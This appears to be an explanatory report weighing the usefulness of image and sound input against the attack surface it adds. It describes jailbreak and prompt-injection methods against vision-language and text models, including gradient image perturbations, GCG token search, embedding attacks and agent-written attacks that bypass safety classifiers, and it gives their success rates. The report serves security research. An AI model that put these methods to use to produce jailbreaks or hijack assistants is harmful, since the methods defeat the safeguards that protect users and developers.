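# Should Capable AI Systems Accept Images and Sound? Usefulness Against Attack Surface

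## How text, images and sound enter a model, and what is at issue

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to text. Most of the leading ones now also accept images, and some accept sound, so a user can photograph a broken boiler and ask what is wrong with it, or ask the question aloud. A language model that accepts images is called a vision-language model.

Every additional kind of input gives attackers another way in. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that images are more vulnerable than text. An image reaches the model as a long list of finely graded numbers, which an attacker can shift slightly without anyone noticing, while a sentence is a short sequence of symbols from a fixed list. Whether developers should open, narrow or close the image and sound channels depends on how much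 that difference matters in practice and how useful the channels are.

### From file to embeddings

A traveller photographs a notice in a railway station and asks an assistant whether the platform is closed. The assistant must convert both the photograph and the question, typed or spoken, into the same form, a sequence of embeddings. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers. In Gemma 4 12B, a model whose weights Google publishes, each embedding contains 3,840 numbers.

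Text takes the simplest route into a model. A program cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a vocabulary of 262,000 entries. Each entry has one row of numbers in a table, and the model copies out the row for each token in the sentence. The 12B model's table holds about a billion numbers. Each position in the sentence holds one token, never something between two tokens, and neighbouring rows in the table may belong to unrelated words.

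The photograph starts as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the older Gemma 3 processes a picture 896 pixels square, or about 2.4 million numbers. The model cuts the picture into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder, a separate network with roughly 417 million adjustable parameters, turns each patch into a list of numbers. Averaging the lists of neighbouring patches reduces the 4,096 lists to 256, and a final matrix multiplication converts each to the length the language model uses. The resulting 256 lists, called embeddings, then join those of the typed question.

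Commercial models work on a similar scale. Claude models use 28-pixel patches and turn an image 1,000 pixels square into 1,296 "visual tokens," according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches and bills a 1,024-pixel square image as 1,229 tokens on GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3 and 4 use 1,120 tokens per image by default, according to Google's *Media resolution*.

The billing term "tokens" is misleading here, because these units are not looked up in a list as text tokens are. *Sema* (2026) describes the idea that models consume everything as discrete tokens as a common misconception that is true only of text. An image patch can produce an embedding that matches no word. Encoding also doesn't necessarily compress the image. In an example from the same paper, an image of about 3 megabytes becomes about 4 megabytes of embeddings.

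Pixels and sound samples are continuous inputs, meaning they consist of many numbers that can each change slightly. The term is slightly loose, since a pixel value has only 256 levels. But changing a value from 137 to 138 gives almost the same colour, while replacing one token with another gives a different word.

Sound can enter a model in two ways. In the older method, a speech recognizer transcribes the words and the language model receives only text. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) calls this cascaded integration. It is easy to build, but the recognizer's mistakes carry over into the answer and each stage adds delay. In the direct method, an audio encoder turns the sound itself into embeddings. Gemma 4's smaller models do this in 40-millisecond slices, so a three-second request recorded at 16,000 samples a second goes from 48,000 numbers to about 75 embeddings.

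Both arrangements are on the market. OpenAI's *Voice agents* offers developers a single model that interprets speech and answers in speech, and also a chained pipeline in which the application can inspect the transcript before the text model responds. A third product, GPT-Live, uses a voice model to talk with the user and sends reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. With transcription, the language model receives only words. The speech recognizer still takes in continuous sound, though, and an attacker may still get it to transcribe the wrong words.

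Processing sound directly may also make less difference than expected. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with pipelines that first transcribe the audio, then pass the text to the same language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its pipeline, but Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. The models retained information about tone of voice but did not use it.

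### Two designs: adapter and early fusion

Developers usually build a vision-language model by training a small network, the adapter, to connect an existing vision encoder to an existing language model. LLaVA, an open research model from 2023, made this pattern standard, and the InternVL and Qwen-VL series adopted it (*From Pixels to Words*, 2026). *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still describes designs with a vision encoder as dominant.

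Developers mostly train these encoders to match pictures with captions. According to *From Pixels to Words*, the encoders therefore keep the gist of a scene and discard texture and fine geometry. However, they don't reliably discard an attacker's faint alterations. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) points out that encoders inherit the weaknesses of earlier image classifiers, and that when an attack causes an encoder to make an error, the error carries through to everything downstream.

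Early fusion uses no separate encoder. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a single network that processes text tokens and raw image patches together from the first layer, with almost no parts specific to images. Gemma 4 12B is built this way. One matrix multiplication turns each patch of 48 by 48 pixels (6,912 numbers) into an embedding. The matrix has 35 million parameters and replaces an encoder of 550 million. Sound enters the same way, 640 samples at a time.

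The language model then has to interpret the input itself. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, trained simple classifiers to identify, from each layer of Gemma 4 12B, which speech sound the model was processing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers scored 0.04 at the embeddings and about 0.65 at layer 11 of 48. An engineer defending an adapter model can inspect, filter or replace the encoder's output before the language model uses it, but an early-fusion model has no comparable point at which to do this.

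Developers may be able to choose either design without losing much capability. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found that the two designs performed about equally well for the same amount of computation, with early fusion slightly ahead when little computation was used. Their largest models had only about 4 billion active parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest systems.

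The meaning of "early fusion" varies between authors. Meta uses the term for Llama 4, which has a vision encoder, and *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) applies it to LLaVA, the standard example of an adapter model. Some models convert images into discrete tokens, like those used for text, from a learned vocabulary. An and colleagues report that the leading models mostly avoid this because the conversion loses information. The same seems to hold for speech. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) found that continuous features worked better on most tasks, though not on recognizing individual speech sounds.

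In both designs, the embeddings of the traveller's question and the photograph end up in the same layers of the same network. The model may have learned to treat them differently, but no hard barrier separates them.

### Who attacks, and what they want

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered by computation to make a model misread it or produce the output the attacker wants. Researchers usually limit the alteration with a perturbation budget, ε, the most that any pixel value may change. A common budget is 16 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. Some attackers do not need this limit because nobody else will look at the image.

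One kind of attacker is the user. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a violent crime, and an input that gets the forbidden answer anyway is a jailbreak. Qi and colleagues studied this kind of attack and computed a single image that led open models to comply with a wide range of harmful requests, including kinds not used to compute it. Such a user writes the whole prompt, can keep retrying and doesn't care whether the image looks like static.

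The other kind of attacker is a third party who never talks to the model. They put an image on a web page, in an email or on a product listing, and wait for someone else's assistant to read it. The victim is the assistant's user, who may not notice anything odd. The attacker usually gets fewer tries and doesn't know what the user will ask. The image also has to look innocent if people will see it.

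Attacks on either side can end in three different results:

- Misperception: the model describes the picture wrongly, for instance by reporting that a closed platform is open.
- Jailbreak: the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse.
- Hijacked action: the model follows the attacker's instructions in place of the user's. When the instructions arrive in material that the model reads, this is prompt injection. Jain and colleagues describe images that caused an assistant to operate tools such as a calendar when the user had asked for nothing of the kind.

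Jailbreaks are mostly sought by users, and the other two results mostly by third parties. A hijacked action does more damage when the assistant can do more. A chatbot with no tools can at worst say something false or harmful, while an agent with access to a mailbox can send messages.

The survey by Jain and colleagues tabulates 65 peer-reviewed works and assigns 20 to misperception and related errors, 21 to jailbreaks, 14 to hijacking and the rest to attacks that corrupt a model during training. Fifty-eight of the works involve images or video and only 9 involve audio, so conclusions about sound rest on much less evidence.

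### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can use a gradient attack, which computes how each input number affects the output and changes the numbers accordingly. Anyone can do this to a model with published weights. The operators of Claude, GPT and Gemini keep theirs secret, so an outsider has two main options. One is to send many queries and learn from the replies. The other is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the image on models they do have and then tries it on the hidden one. A product may also fall between these cases if it combines a secret language model with a public vision encoder, because the attacker then has the encoder's weights but not the language model's.

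An attacker may know the defence without knowing the model's weights, or the reverse. An adaptive attack is designed around a known defence. If a service compresses every image before the model receives it, an adaptive attacker includes the compression in the computation and looks for an image that still works afterwards. A defence's success against older attacks designed without knowledge of it is weak evidence that it will stop an adaptive attack.

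The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, needs similar care because each study defines success in its own way. One study may count any reply that isn't a refusal, while another may count only replies that would really help a criminal, so a 90% rate in the first may describe a weaker attack than a 60% rate in the second.

### The choices, and the added risk

A developer who worries about continuous inputs has roughly six options, several of which combine well:

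- Refuse them and accept text only.
- Make them coarser. Quantization, which rounds an input to a small set of allowed values, is one method, and compression is another. Services already shrink pictures for reasons of cost: on recent Claude models an image of 3840 by 2160 pixels comes down to 2576 by 1449.
- Clean them. Purification passes the input through a model that rebuilds it without, one hopes, the attacker's changes.
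- Convert them to text in a separate module, so that the main model receives a description or a transcript.
- Limit their influence, by restricting who may send images or what an assistant may do after reading one.
- Accept them as they are and harden the model, chiefly through adversarial training, which means training it on attacked inputs.

There is even a proposal in the opposite direction, to feed models nothing but images, with the text drawn as a picture.

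Text stays open under all six options. Closing the image channel therefore prevents only the harm that attackers could not have caused through text, and it makes sense when

*H*(text + images) − *H*(text alone) > *U*

The first term is the expected harm when attackers can use both channels. The second is the expected harm without the image channel, including harm from attackers who switch from images to text. The difference between them is the added risk of accepting images. *U* is the usefulness that the developer and users give up. For a milder measure, such as compression, the second term is the expected harm with compressed images, and *U* is only the accuracy lost to compression. Harm and usefulness have no natural common unit, so the inequality is more useful for organizing the argument than for settling it.

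The risk added by accepting images depends on how often text attacks already succeed, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to equate that risk with the success rate of image attacks. Suppose image attacks obtain a forbidden answer in 90% of cases and text attacks in 85%. An attacker who tries both succeeds in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on whether the two methods fail on the same requests. Refusing images would therefore lower the attacker's success rate by 5 to 15 percentage points. If text attacks worked in only 20% of cases, refusing images would lower it by 70 to 80 points. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by measuring image attacks alone.

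Some attackers can switch to text more easily than others. A user attempting a jailbreak writes the whole prompt and can switch at once, though a text attack may take more time or skill. A third party can switch if the assistant also reads text from strangers, as it does when it browses the web or handles email, but not if strangers can submit only photographs. Misperception is a special case, because a model that accepts no photographs cannot misread one. Someone or something else must then look at the station notice, and their mistakes count toward *H*(text alone).

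## What images and sound add to usefulness

Closing a channel gives up much more usefulness when people use it to send information that nobody could have typed than when typing would have worked. *U*, the usefulness given up, therefore depends on what people send as well as how often they send it.

### How much people use them

More than one in six US searches in AI Mode, Google's conversational search service, use voice, images or video, according to Google's May 2026 report *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* The service has over a billion monthly users worldwide. Image searches in AI Mode have grown by more than 40% a month since it opened in May 2025. Eleven months at that rate would multiply them about fortyfold, though Google doesn't publish the starting number. The head of Google's AI search team said in a July 2025 interview, reported by the trade site PPC Land, that visual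 searches across all of Google had risen 65% in a year.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia made up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages from individual accounts in the second quarter of 2026, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The category includes making pictures as well as analysing them, and it grew after OpenAI released a new image generator in April. The share of messages with a picture attached could therefore be much lower than these figures, or higher if OpenAI counts a photographed homework problem as tutoring.

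These percentages are a poor measure of how much people depend on images and sound. Google's one in six includes spoken questions, though a transcript would usually work as well. A blind person's photograph of a medicine bottle counts the same as a sighted person's photograph of a page whose text they could have copied.

### What text could replace

A text-only model can use a chest X-ray only if someone describes it, and a radiologist who describes it has already done most of the work of interpreting it. A driving scene changes faster than anyone could describe it, and a robot reaching for a cup needs a more exact position than a description usually gives. Photographs also help when people don't know what to describe. The owner of a broken boiler, for example, often doesn't know which valve or warning light matters.

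Blind users depend on the camera most directly because they can't see the scene they would otherwise have to describe in text. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, has offered AI descriptions of photographs since 2023. Users can still ask a volunteer, but not everyone wants to show a stranger a letter from the bank. Neither Google nor OpenAI counts blind users separately in these figures.

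Some of this value remains even if a general assistant refuses images, because a hospital can run a dedicated model for scans and a car has its own cameras and software. But the boiler owner and the blind user would lose some of it.

Models also use pictures less well than words. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with pictures of the things they name, and every model did worse. Scores fell much less when the replacement was a picture of the written word, so most of the difficulty lay in recognizing the pictured thing. When a user already has a good word for something, the word is a better input than a picture.

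Converting charts, page layout or tone of voice to text can lose information, and the amount lost varies a lot. *PixelWorld* (Lyu, Ma and Chen, 2025) gave models the same tasks as text and as images. On questions about slide decks, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 34.2 points higher with pictures of the slides than with text extracted from them, and GPT-4o scored 29.2 points higher. The extracted text came with a dataset from 2023, so a better extractor might close some of the gap.

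In geometry, by contrast, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 10.7 points lower on the MathVerse test when it worked from a diagram than when a detailed written description replaced the diagram. A thorough description can therefore be more useful than an image, but somebody has to write it. Similarly, an agent that operates a computer can work from either a screenshot or a text description of the screen.

Models can answer questions better from images of real document pages than from text, even when the answer is in the prose. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about scientific papers, leaving out questions that depended on tables or figures. GPT-5.2 answered 77% correctly from page images and 52% from text. The researchers suggest the images helped because PDF pages resemble what the models saw in training. But they selected the relevant pages before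 making the images, which may have made the answers easier to find.

Tone of voice is a weaker reason to accept sound than it seems. The speech models in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* made no use of tone, so they would have lost little by working from transcripts, even though a transcript of the word "fine" doesn't show whether the speaker is furious.

Typed documents have a good text version, usually the file itself. Scans need transcription, which recent models do well. In *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, Ge (2026) had two open models transcribe articles from images. Qwen3.8-27B recovered 98.7% of the words and Kimi-K3 recovered 99.8%. When Ge replaced the images with Kimi-K3's own transcript, the model's accuracy returned to its level with the original text. Text whose spacing carries meaning is an exception. Several models that Sun and colleagues tested scored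 zero on a Python programming test when they had to transcribe the problem first, apparently because the transcripts lost the indentation.

### The proposal to use images for everything

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that perhaps "all inputs to LLMs should only ever be images", including typed text (Fortune, 2025). One of his reasons was compression. Wei, Sun and Li (2025) had just shown in *DeepSeek-OCR* that a model could transcribe a page from far fewer embeddings, which they call vision tokens, than the same text takes up as text tokens.

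Their encoder cuts a page image 1,024 pixels square into 4,096 patches. A small network compares each patch mainly with its neighbours, which limits the computation needed. Two further layers merge the results into 256 vision tokens. A larger network relates every part of the page to every other part only after this merging, and a language model then writes out the text. Smaller page images yield 100 or 64 vision tokens.

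A vision token in DeepSeek-OCR has room for the content of ten text tokens. Each text token is one choice from about 129,000, which is at most 17 bits of information, so ten of them need at most 170 bits. The merging layers produce 1,024 numbers for each vision token, or about 16,000 bits at 16 bits a number. The embedding of a text token also has plenty of spare room, but a tokenizer puts only one token in each position.

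Wei and colleagues tested 100 English pages of 600 to 1,300 text tokens each. With 100 vision tokens per page, the model transcribed pages at 9.7-fold compression with 96.8% accuracy. With 64, it transcribed the longest pages, at 19.7-fold compression, with 59.1% accuracy. The widely repeated "97% at tenfold, 60% at twentyfold" comes from these measurements, and the second figure is based on four pages. The model did much worse on dense layouts such as newspapers, where 64 vision tokens gave an error score of 0.94 (0 is a perfect copy).

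The model may also have guessed many of the words. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) corrupted the words and sentences on the page so that context no longer helped, and accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. Guessing from context is dangerous in a list of account numbers, though tolerable in a novel. The researchers also found that the model's performance collapsed at around 10,000 text tokens, a problem for a technique meant for long documents. DeepSeek has since published a successor, *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026), which uses a language model as its vision encoder.

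Transcribing a page is different from answering questions about it, and Wei and colleagues present their work as an initial exploration. *Glyph* (2025) trained a model to answer questions from pictures of long texts. At about 3.3-fold compression, the model matched text-only models of similar size. But Ge found that its accuracy on questions about long articles fell from 79% with typed text to 68% with pictures of the text.

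### Whether the gap has closed

*PixelWorld* is the main early evidence against the proposal. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Lyu and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 15.5 points when it received the questions as pictures. It lost 16.8 points on programming problems and 4.6 on questions about tables. GPT-4o lost more than 25 points on MMLU-Pro. Some of the loss may come from visual noise that Lyu and colleagues added to imitate a camera. The noise is reasonable for testing photographed text, but it makes the test unfair to Karpathy's idea, in which software would draw the text cleanly.

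Results for newer models are mostly better:

| Model | Test | Score from text (%) | Score from images (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU, exam questions | 92.3 | 90.9 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | GPQA, graduate science | 81.3 | 80.1 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | GSM8K, school mathematics | 95.8 | 96.5 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | SQuAD, Wikipedia pages | 97.5 | 71.7 | Sun and colleagues |
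| Kimi-K3 | QuALITY, long articles | 95.1 | 92.0 | Ge |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | QuALITY, long articles | 93.9 | 91.2 | Ge |
| Qwen3.8-27B | QuALITY, long articles | 92.7 | 88.2 | Ge |
| Kimi-K3 | RULER, 128,000 tokens | 96.0 | 77.7 | Ge |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | RULER, 128,000 tokens | 93.3 | 90.7 | Ge |

For short questions, the best models have nearly closed the gap. For long documents, the gap depends on the model, as the two RULER results show. The trend over time is less certain than the table suggests, because the two generations of models were mostly tested on different benchmarks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o lost 0.6 points in *PixelWorld*, and GPT-5.2 lost 2.2 in the newer study. The SQuAD result may be partly due to the screenshots, which can show much more of a Wikipedia page than the passage in the text version. Smaller models can still do very badly. Qwen3-VL-8B,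 for example, fell from 94% to 31% on GSM8K. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which compared 18 models, found a smaller gap when a question came with another picture for context.

Sun and colleagues trace much of the drop in scores from text to images to missing reasoning. When given a picture instead of typed text, the models they analysed wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter and skipped the working. Training two open models on their own reasoning from the typed versions raised their image scores to or above their text scores, so the gap looks more like a training problem than a limit of image input. The choice of font also changed scores by up to 47 points, and handwriting was the worst.

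By contrast, the general-purpose models in Ge's tests wrote 1.5 to 3.5 times as much when they read images as when they read text. Ge suggests that a model trained to reason at length responds to the extra difficulty by thinking longer, while other models answer too early. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about a point lower and wrote 50% more even when the images took up as many tokens as the text, so compression alone can't explain the difference.

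The extra writing eats into the savings. Images are cheaper than text when

(1 − 1/*c*) / (*r* − 1) > *w* × *D* / *P*

Here *c* is the compression of the input, *r* is the factor by which the output grows, *P* is the number of input tokens as text, *D* is the number of output tokens when the model is given text, and *w* is the price of an output token relative to an input token. For Kimi-K3 on long articles, *c* was 1.78 and *r* was 2.06, so the left side is 0.41. With an article of 5,900 tokens and output at five times the input price, images save money only if the model would write fewer than about 490 tokens when given the text. For Qwen3.8-27B the limit is about 270. At list prices, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost 13–17% less with images on these articles, a much smaller saving than "tenfold compression" suggests, and Qwen3.8-27B cost 32% more.

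### What an image-only model would give an attacker

A model that accepted only images would receive all text as images, which are continuous inputs. The developer could no longer disable image input, because the model would have no other kind. How much this helps an attacker depends on who converts the text into images.

If the operator draws the text in one font and size, black on white, and the attacker supplies only the characters, the same string always produces the same pixels. An attacker with the model's weights can still compute which pixel changes would push the model toward a harmful answer, but cannot make them directly and must search among discrete characters instead. With 100 permitted characters, a 1,000-character page has 10^2,000 possible versions, while a greyscale image 1,024 pixels square has about 10^2,500,000. There are still far too many strings to check, so the arrangement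 would not stop attacks that work through the meaning of the words.

Rendering text as an image would remove a few tricks. Invisible characters disappear, and a Latin "a" and its Cyrillic lookalike, which are different tokens to a text model, become nearly identical shapes. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Clean Accuracy* that small models built to read only pixels lost substantially less accuracy to typing errors than comparable text models, although they were harder to train and less accurate on clean English. In judging whether film reviews were positive, the pixel model PIXEL reached 86% and the text model BERT 92%.

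Tang and colleagues' results can't show whether that tolerance would help against a deliberate attack, because typing errors are not chosen to cause harm. A model that reacts only slightly to one changed letter may be harder to disrupt, but attacks on it may also be easier to find, because the gradient would be a better guide to which letter to change next.

The protection weakens once the attacker can influence how the text looks. A web page's author sets its colours, fonts and background pictures, and a PDF can contain fonts that its author designed. Even if the operator's software takes the screenshot, the page's author can choose almost every pixel in it. The operator could extract the characters and redraw them in a standard font, but this would lose the layout that made slides so much easier to understand as images. Charts and photographs can't be redrawn this way, so an image-only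 model that accepts them still has to accept pixels from untrusted sources.

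## Why attacks are easier to compute in pixels and sound than in words

In a gradient attack on an image, the attacker can make all the helpful pixel changes at once. With text, the attacker can also compute a gradient but can't take small steps along it, because there is no valid input between one token and another. It is less clear whether this makes text models safer or only makes attacks on them slower to find.

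### Following the gradient in an image

The attacker first chooses a target, the text that the model should produce. For a jailbreak, this is usually just an agreeable opening sentence. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that a model that begins a harmful reply tends to continue it without further help. The loss measures how far the model is from producing the target:

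*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(target | image *x*, question)

The loss is 6.9 if the model gives the target a probability of one in a thousand, and about 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

One backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss for every pixel value. The attacker then updates the image:

*x* ← clip(*x* − α · sign(∇*L*(*x*)))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount, α, whichever lowers the loss. The clipping, called projection, pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original and keeps all values between 0 and 255. If ε is 16, a pixel value that began at 137 can end anywhere from 121 to 153. The attacker repeats the update many times, then rounds the values to whole numbers to produce an ordinary image file.

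The method works because tiny effects add up. An image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. Suppose changing any one of them by one level alters the loss by 0.00001. Changing them all by one level, each in the direction that lowers the loss, reduces it by about 1.5, which makes the target about 4.5 times as likely. In practice, each value's effect on the loss shifts as the image changes, so the attacker recalculates these effects after every step.

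Even so, the basic recipe sometimes fails. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, could not use it to make LLaVA produce exact sentences. They replaced the clipping with a smooth function and averaged the gradients over successive steps. Their version, VMA, worked in about 90% of cases on four open models. But Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, had already made a LLaVA model produce an exact sentence 99% of the time with a method close to the basic recipe, using up to 12 hours of GPU time on each image. Image attacks are easier than text attacks, but they can still take a lot of computing and some skill.

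### Why the step has no counterpart in text

An attacker can also compute a gradient for the embeddings of text tokens. But Gemma 4 12B's 262,000 tokens are scattered points in a space of 3,840 dimensions, and a small step away from one lands between them. *MixAT* (2025) notes that an embedding altered this way generally corresponds to no token. An attacker can't type an embedding that has no matching token, but can save an altered pixel value, such as 138, in an image file.

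Rounding an altered embedding to the nearest token doesn't help much, because the nearest token is usually the one the attacker started from. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), which studies training methods rather than jailbreaks, shifted the embeddings of its inputs and looked up the closest token to each. In every task, the closest token was always the original one.

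Some attacks optimize a continuous stand-in for the text and convert it to tokens during or after the optimization. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) adds a term to the loss that draws the embeddings towards real tokens. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested two earlier attacks of this kind, PEZ and GBDA, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacks had to make a model reproduce each of 100 harmful strings exactly, and neither succeeded with any string on either of the two models tested.

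### Greedy coordinate search

Zou and colleagues' own method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, uses real tokens throughout. The attacker appends a short string of arbitrary tokens to the request and then repeats three steps:

1. Use the gradient to estimate, for each position in the string and each token in the vocabulary, how much a swap would change the loss.
2. Pick a random sample of swaps from those with the best estimates, and run the model on each to measure the true loss.
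3. Make the one swap that gives the lowest loss.

With a vocabulary the size of Gemma 4's, a string of 20 tokens allows about 5.2 million single swaps. The gradient reduces these to a shortlist, but it can't pick the winner. Its estimate for replacing one token with another is

*L*(new) ≈ *L*(old) + *g* · (*e*(new) − *e*(old))

where *g* is the gradient and *e* is a token's embedding. A straight-line estimate like this is reliable over short distances, and a swap usually covers a long one. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out another flaw. The product in the formula increases with distance as well as with direction, so a faraway token that lies only roughly the right way can outrank a nearer one that lies exactly the right way. The attacker therefore has to test the candidates. An image attack adjusts every pixel after one pass forward and one back, while greedy coordinate search runs the model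 hundreds of times to change one token.

An older method, AutoPrompt, chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues spread the same number of tests over all positions. This raised the share of harmful strings they could extract exactly from 25% to 88% on Vicuna, an open chat model, and from 3% to 57% on Llama 2. The models were the same in both cases, so AutoPrompt had failed mostly because of how it searched.

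### The comparisons of 2023

Qi and colleagues made an early attempt to compare image and text attacks on equal terms. They used the same loss, the same harmful sentences and the same number of steps for both, and they gave the text as many positions in the model's input as the image took up. The text attack needed roughly 12 times as much computation as the image attack.

That figure compares the computation needed for an equal number of steps, not for an equally good attack. Qi and colleagues also used a method from the AutoPrompt family, which worked less well than greedy coordinate search. Ashwinee Panda, one of the researchers, later said in *When Images Fool AI Models*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that finding the right words is harder than changing a few pixels. The experiment supports the claim that finding them takes more effort, but it can't show whether the right words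 exist.

Carlini and colleagues addressed that question directly. Their image attack made all four vision-language systems they tested produce toxic output every time. The best text attack of the day, ARCA, could alter 30 tokens and still succeeded against Vicuna in at most 8% of attempts. (They counted any reply that contained the chosen toxic words, including one in which the model swore at the user and then explained that it was joking.)

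A failed attack can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built a test with known answers. They took passages from Wikipedia and tried up to a million short token sequences in front of each, looking for one that made GPT-2 continue with a very unlikely token. They then ran the attacks ARCA and GBDA on the cases where this brute-force search had succeeded. ARCA found a working sequence in 11% of them and GBDA in 3%. When the attacks could use ten times as many tokens, those rates rose to 31% and 10%.

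The GPT-2 result shows that the text attacks of the time were too weak for their failure to count as evidence of safety. It doesn't prove that every safety-trained model has a string that would make it misbehave, because GPT-2 is a small, old model without safety training and the target tokens were harmless. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed, partly because the image attacks had already found embeddings that made the language models misbehave.

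Bailey and colleagues then compared image attacks on LLaVA with a text attack found by greedy coordinate search. They let the text attack use any 32 tokens, the same number of positions they reported for an image.

| Attacker's goal | Image, ε = 16 (% success) | Image, ε = 2 (% success) | Text (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model output an exact sentence | 99 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Make it copy the user's message into an email command | 90 | 0 | 0 |
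| Jailbreak | 92 | 8 | 82 |

The gap was modest for jailbreaks and very large for the two goals that required exact output, although strict scoring accounts for part of the larger gap. Most of the text attack's failures on the first goal contained the right sentence followed by some wrong tokens. That goal was also harder than the one Zou and colleagues set when they extracted 88% of target strings from Vicuna, where the attacker wrote the whole prompt and computed a new one for each target. Bailey and colleagues needed a single attack string that would work after any user request, which is closer to what a third-party attacker faces.

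They also made images that imitate a written prompt. They first tried to give the image the same embeddings as the prompt, but couldn't get close enough to affect the model. Instead, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its next tokens when given the prompt alongside thousands of unrelated questions, then adjusted the image until it produced similar probabilities without the prompt. Their test prompt was a false statement that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. With the finished image, the model named the Tiber as the river beside the tower.

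This worked on 85% of test questions when the pixels could take any value, on 40% with a budget of 32, and on 10% with a budget of 16. The written prompt worked on all of them. An attacker who can give the model plain text would therefore have done better with text. The image is useful to an attacker who can't, or who wants to hide the instruction from people looking at the picture.

### Whether text attacks have caught up

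The conjecture came true for the models of the day within weeks. Zou and colleagues, including Carlini, obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna and 56 of 100 from Llama 2 by computing a separate string for each behaviour. A single string computed on 25 requests did better on Llama 2, succeeding on 84% of requests not used in the search. An attacker who finds a string that works for many requests can reuse or share it without repeating the search.

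Later work has made the search more efficient. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) describes attacks that improve the target sentence, the starting string or the position of the added tokens, and another that trains a separate model to generate the strings. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 published methods, had them write better ones, and tested every method on a fixed computing budget. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. The best published method got 48% of requests about weapons of mass destruction past it, and the best agent-written method got 80% past. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection, the agents raised the success rate from 82% to 100% with methods developed on unrelated models.

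Each attack on the OpenAI model was limited to 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, which would take about 12 minutes at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for one data-centre GPU. A determined attacker who has the weights could easily run a search that short. The Meta result of 100% is less alarming than it sounds, because the attacker only had to make the model output one fixed word. *Claudini* tested no image attacks, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the gap would remain if text and image attacks used the same amount of computation.

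Text-only models are also easier to attack when the attacker isn't restricted to real tokens. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) changed the embeddings of such models directly, using the same signed step that attackers use on pixels. For all the models they tested, they got at least one success during the attack on essentially every harmful request, and they did so orders of magnitude faster than earlier attacks. The language model itself was vulnerable, and the tokenizer had made that weakness hard to reach. An image attack is roughly an embedding attack carried out through the vision encoder.

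Still, Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on how far the embeddings could move, and there may be no sentence that has the same effect as the embeddings they found. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) judged embedding attacks considerably more powerful than token attacks "at least currently". *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), which itself proposes an embedding attack, acknowledges that fast token searches can be highly competitive when time is short.

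For jailbreaks by someone with the weights, most of the early gap existed because text attacks took more computation to find, and much of that extra computation is no longer needed. There is weaker evidence that the gap has narrowed for exact control of the output across requests the attacker can't predict, where images had their largest lead in 2023. Images are also easier to alter without anyone noticing, an advantage that matters mainly to third parties and that faster search doesn't remove. A picture altered only slightly still looks like the original, while the strings from greedy coordinate search are mostly gibberish. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits its text attack to replacing one word so that readers won't notice.

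Slow text search is also a problem for defenders. Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout training, and *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) describes token searches as needing too much compute for this. It trains models on embedding attacks instead, in the hope that resistance to those will carry over to text.

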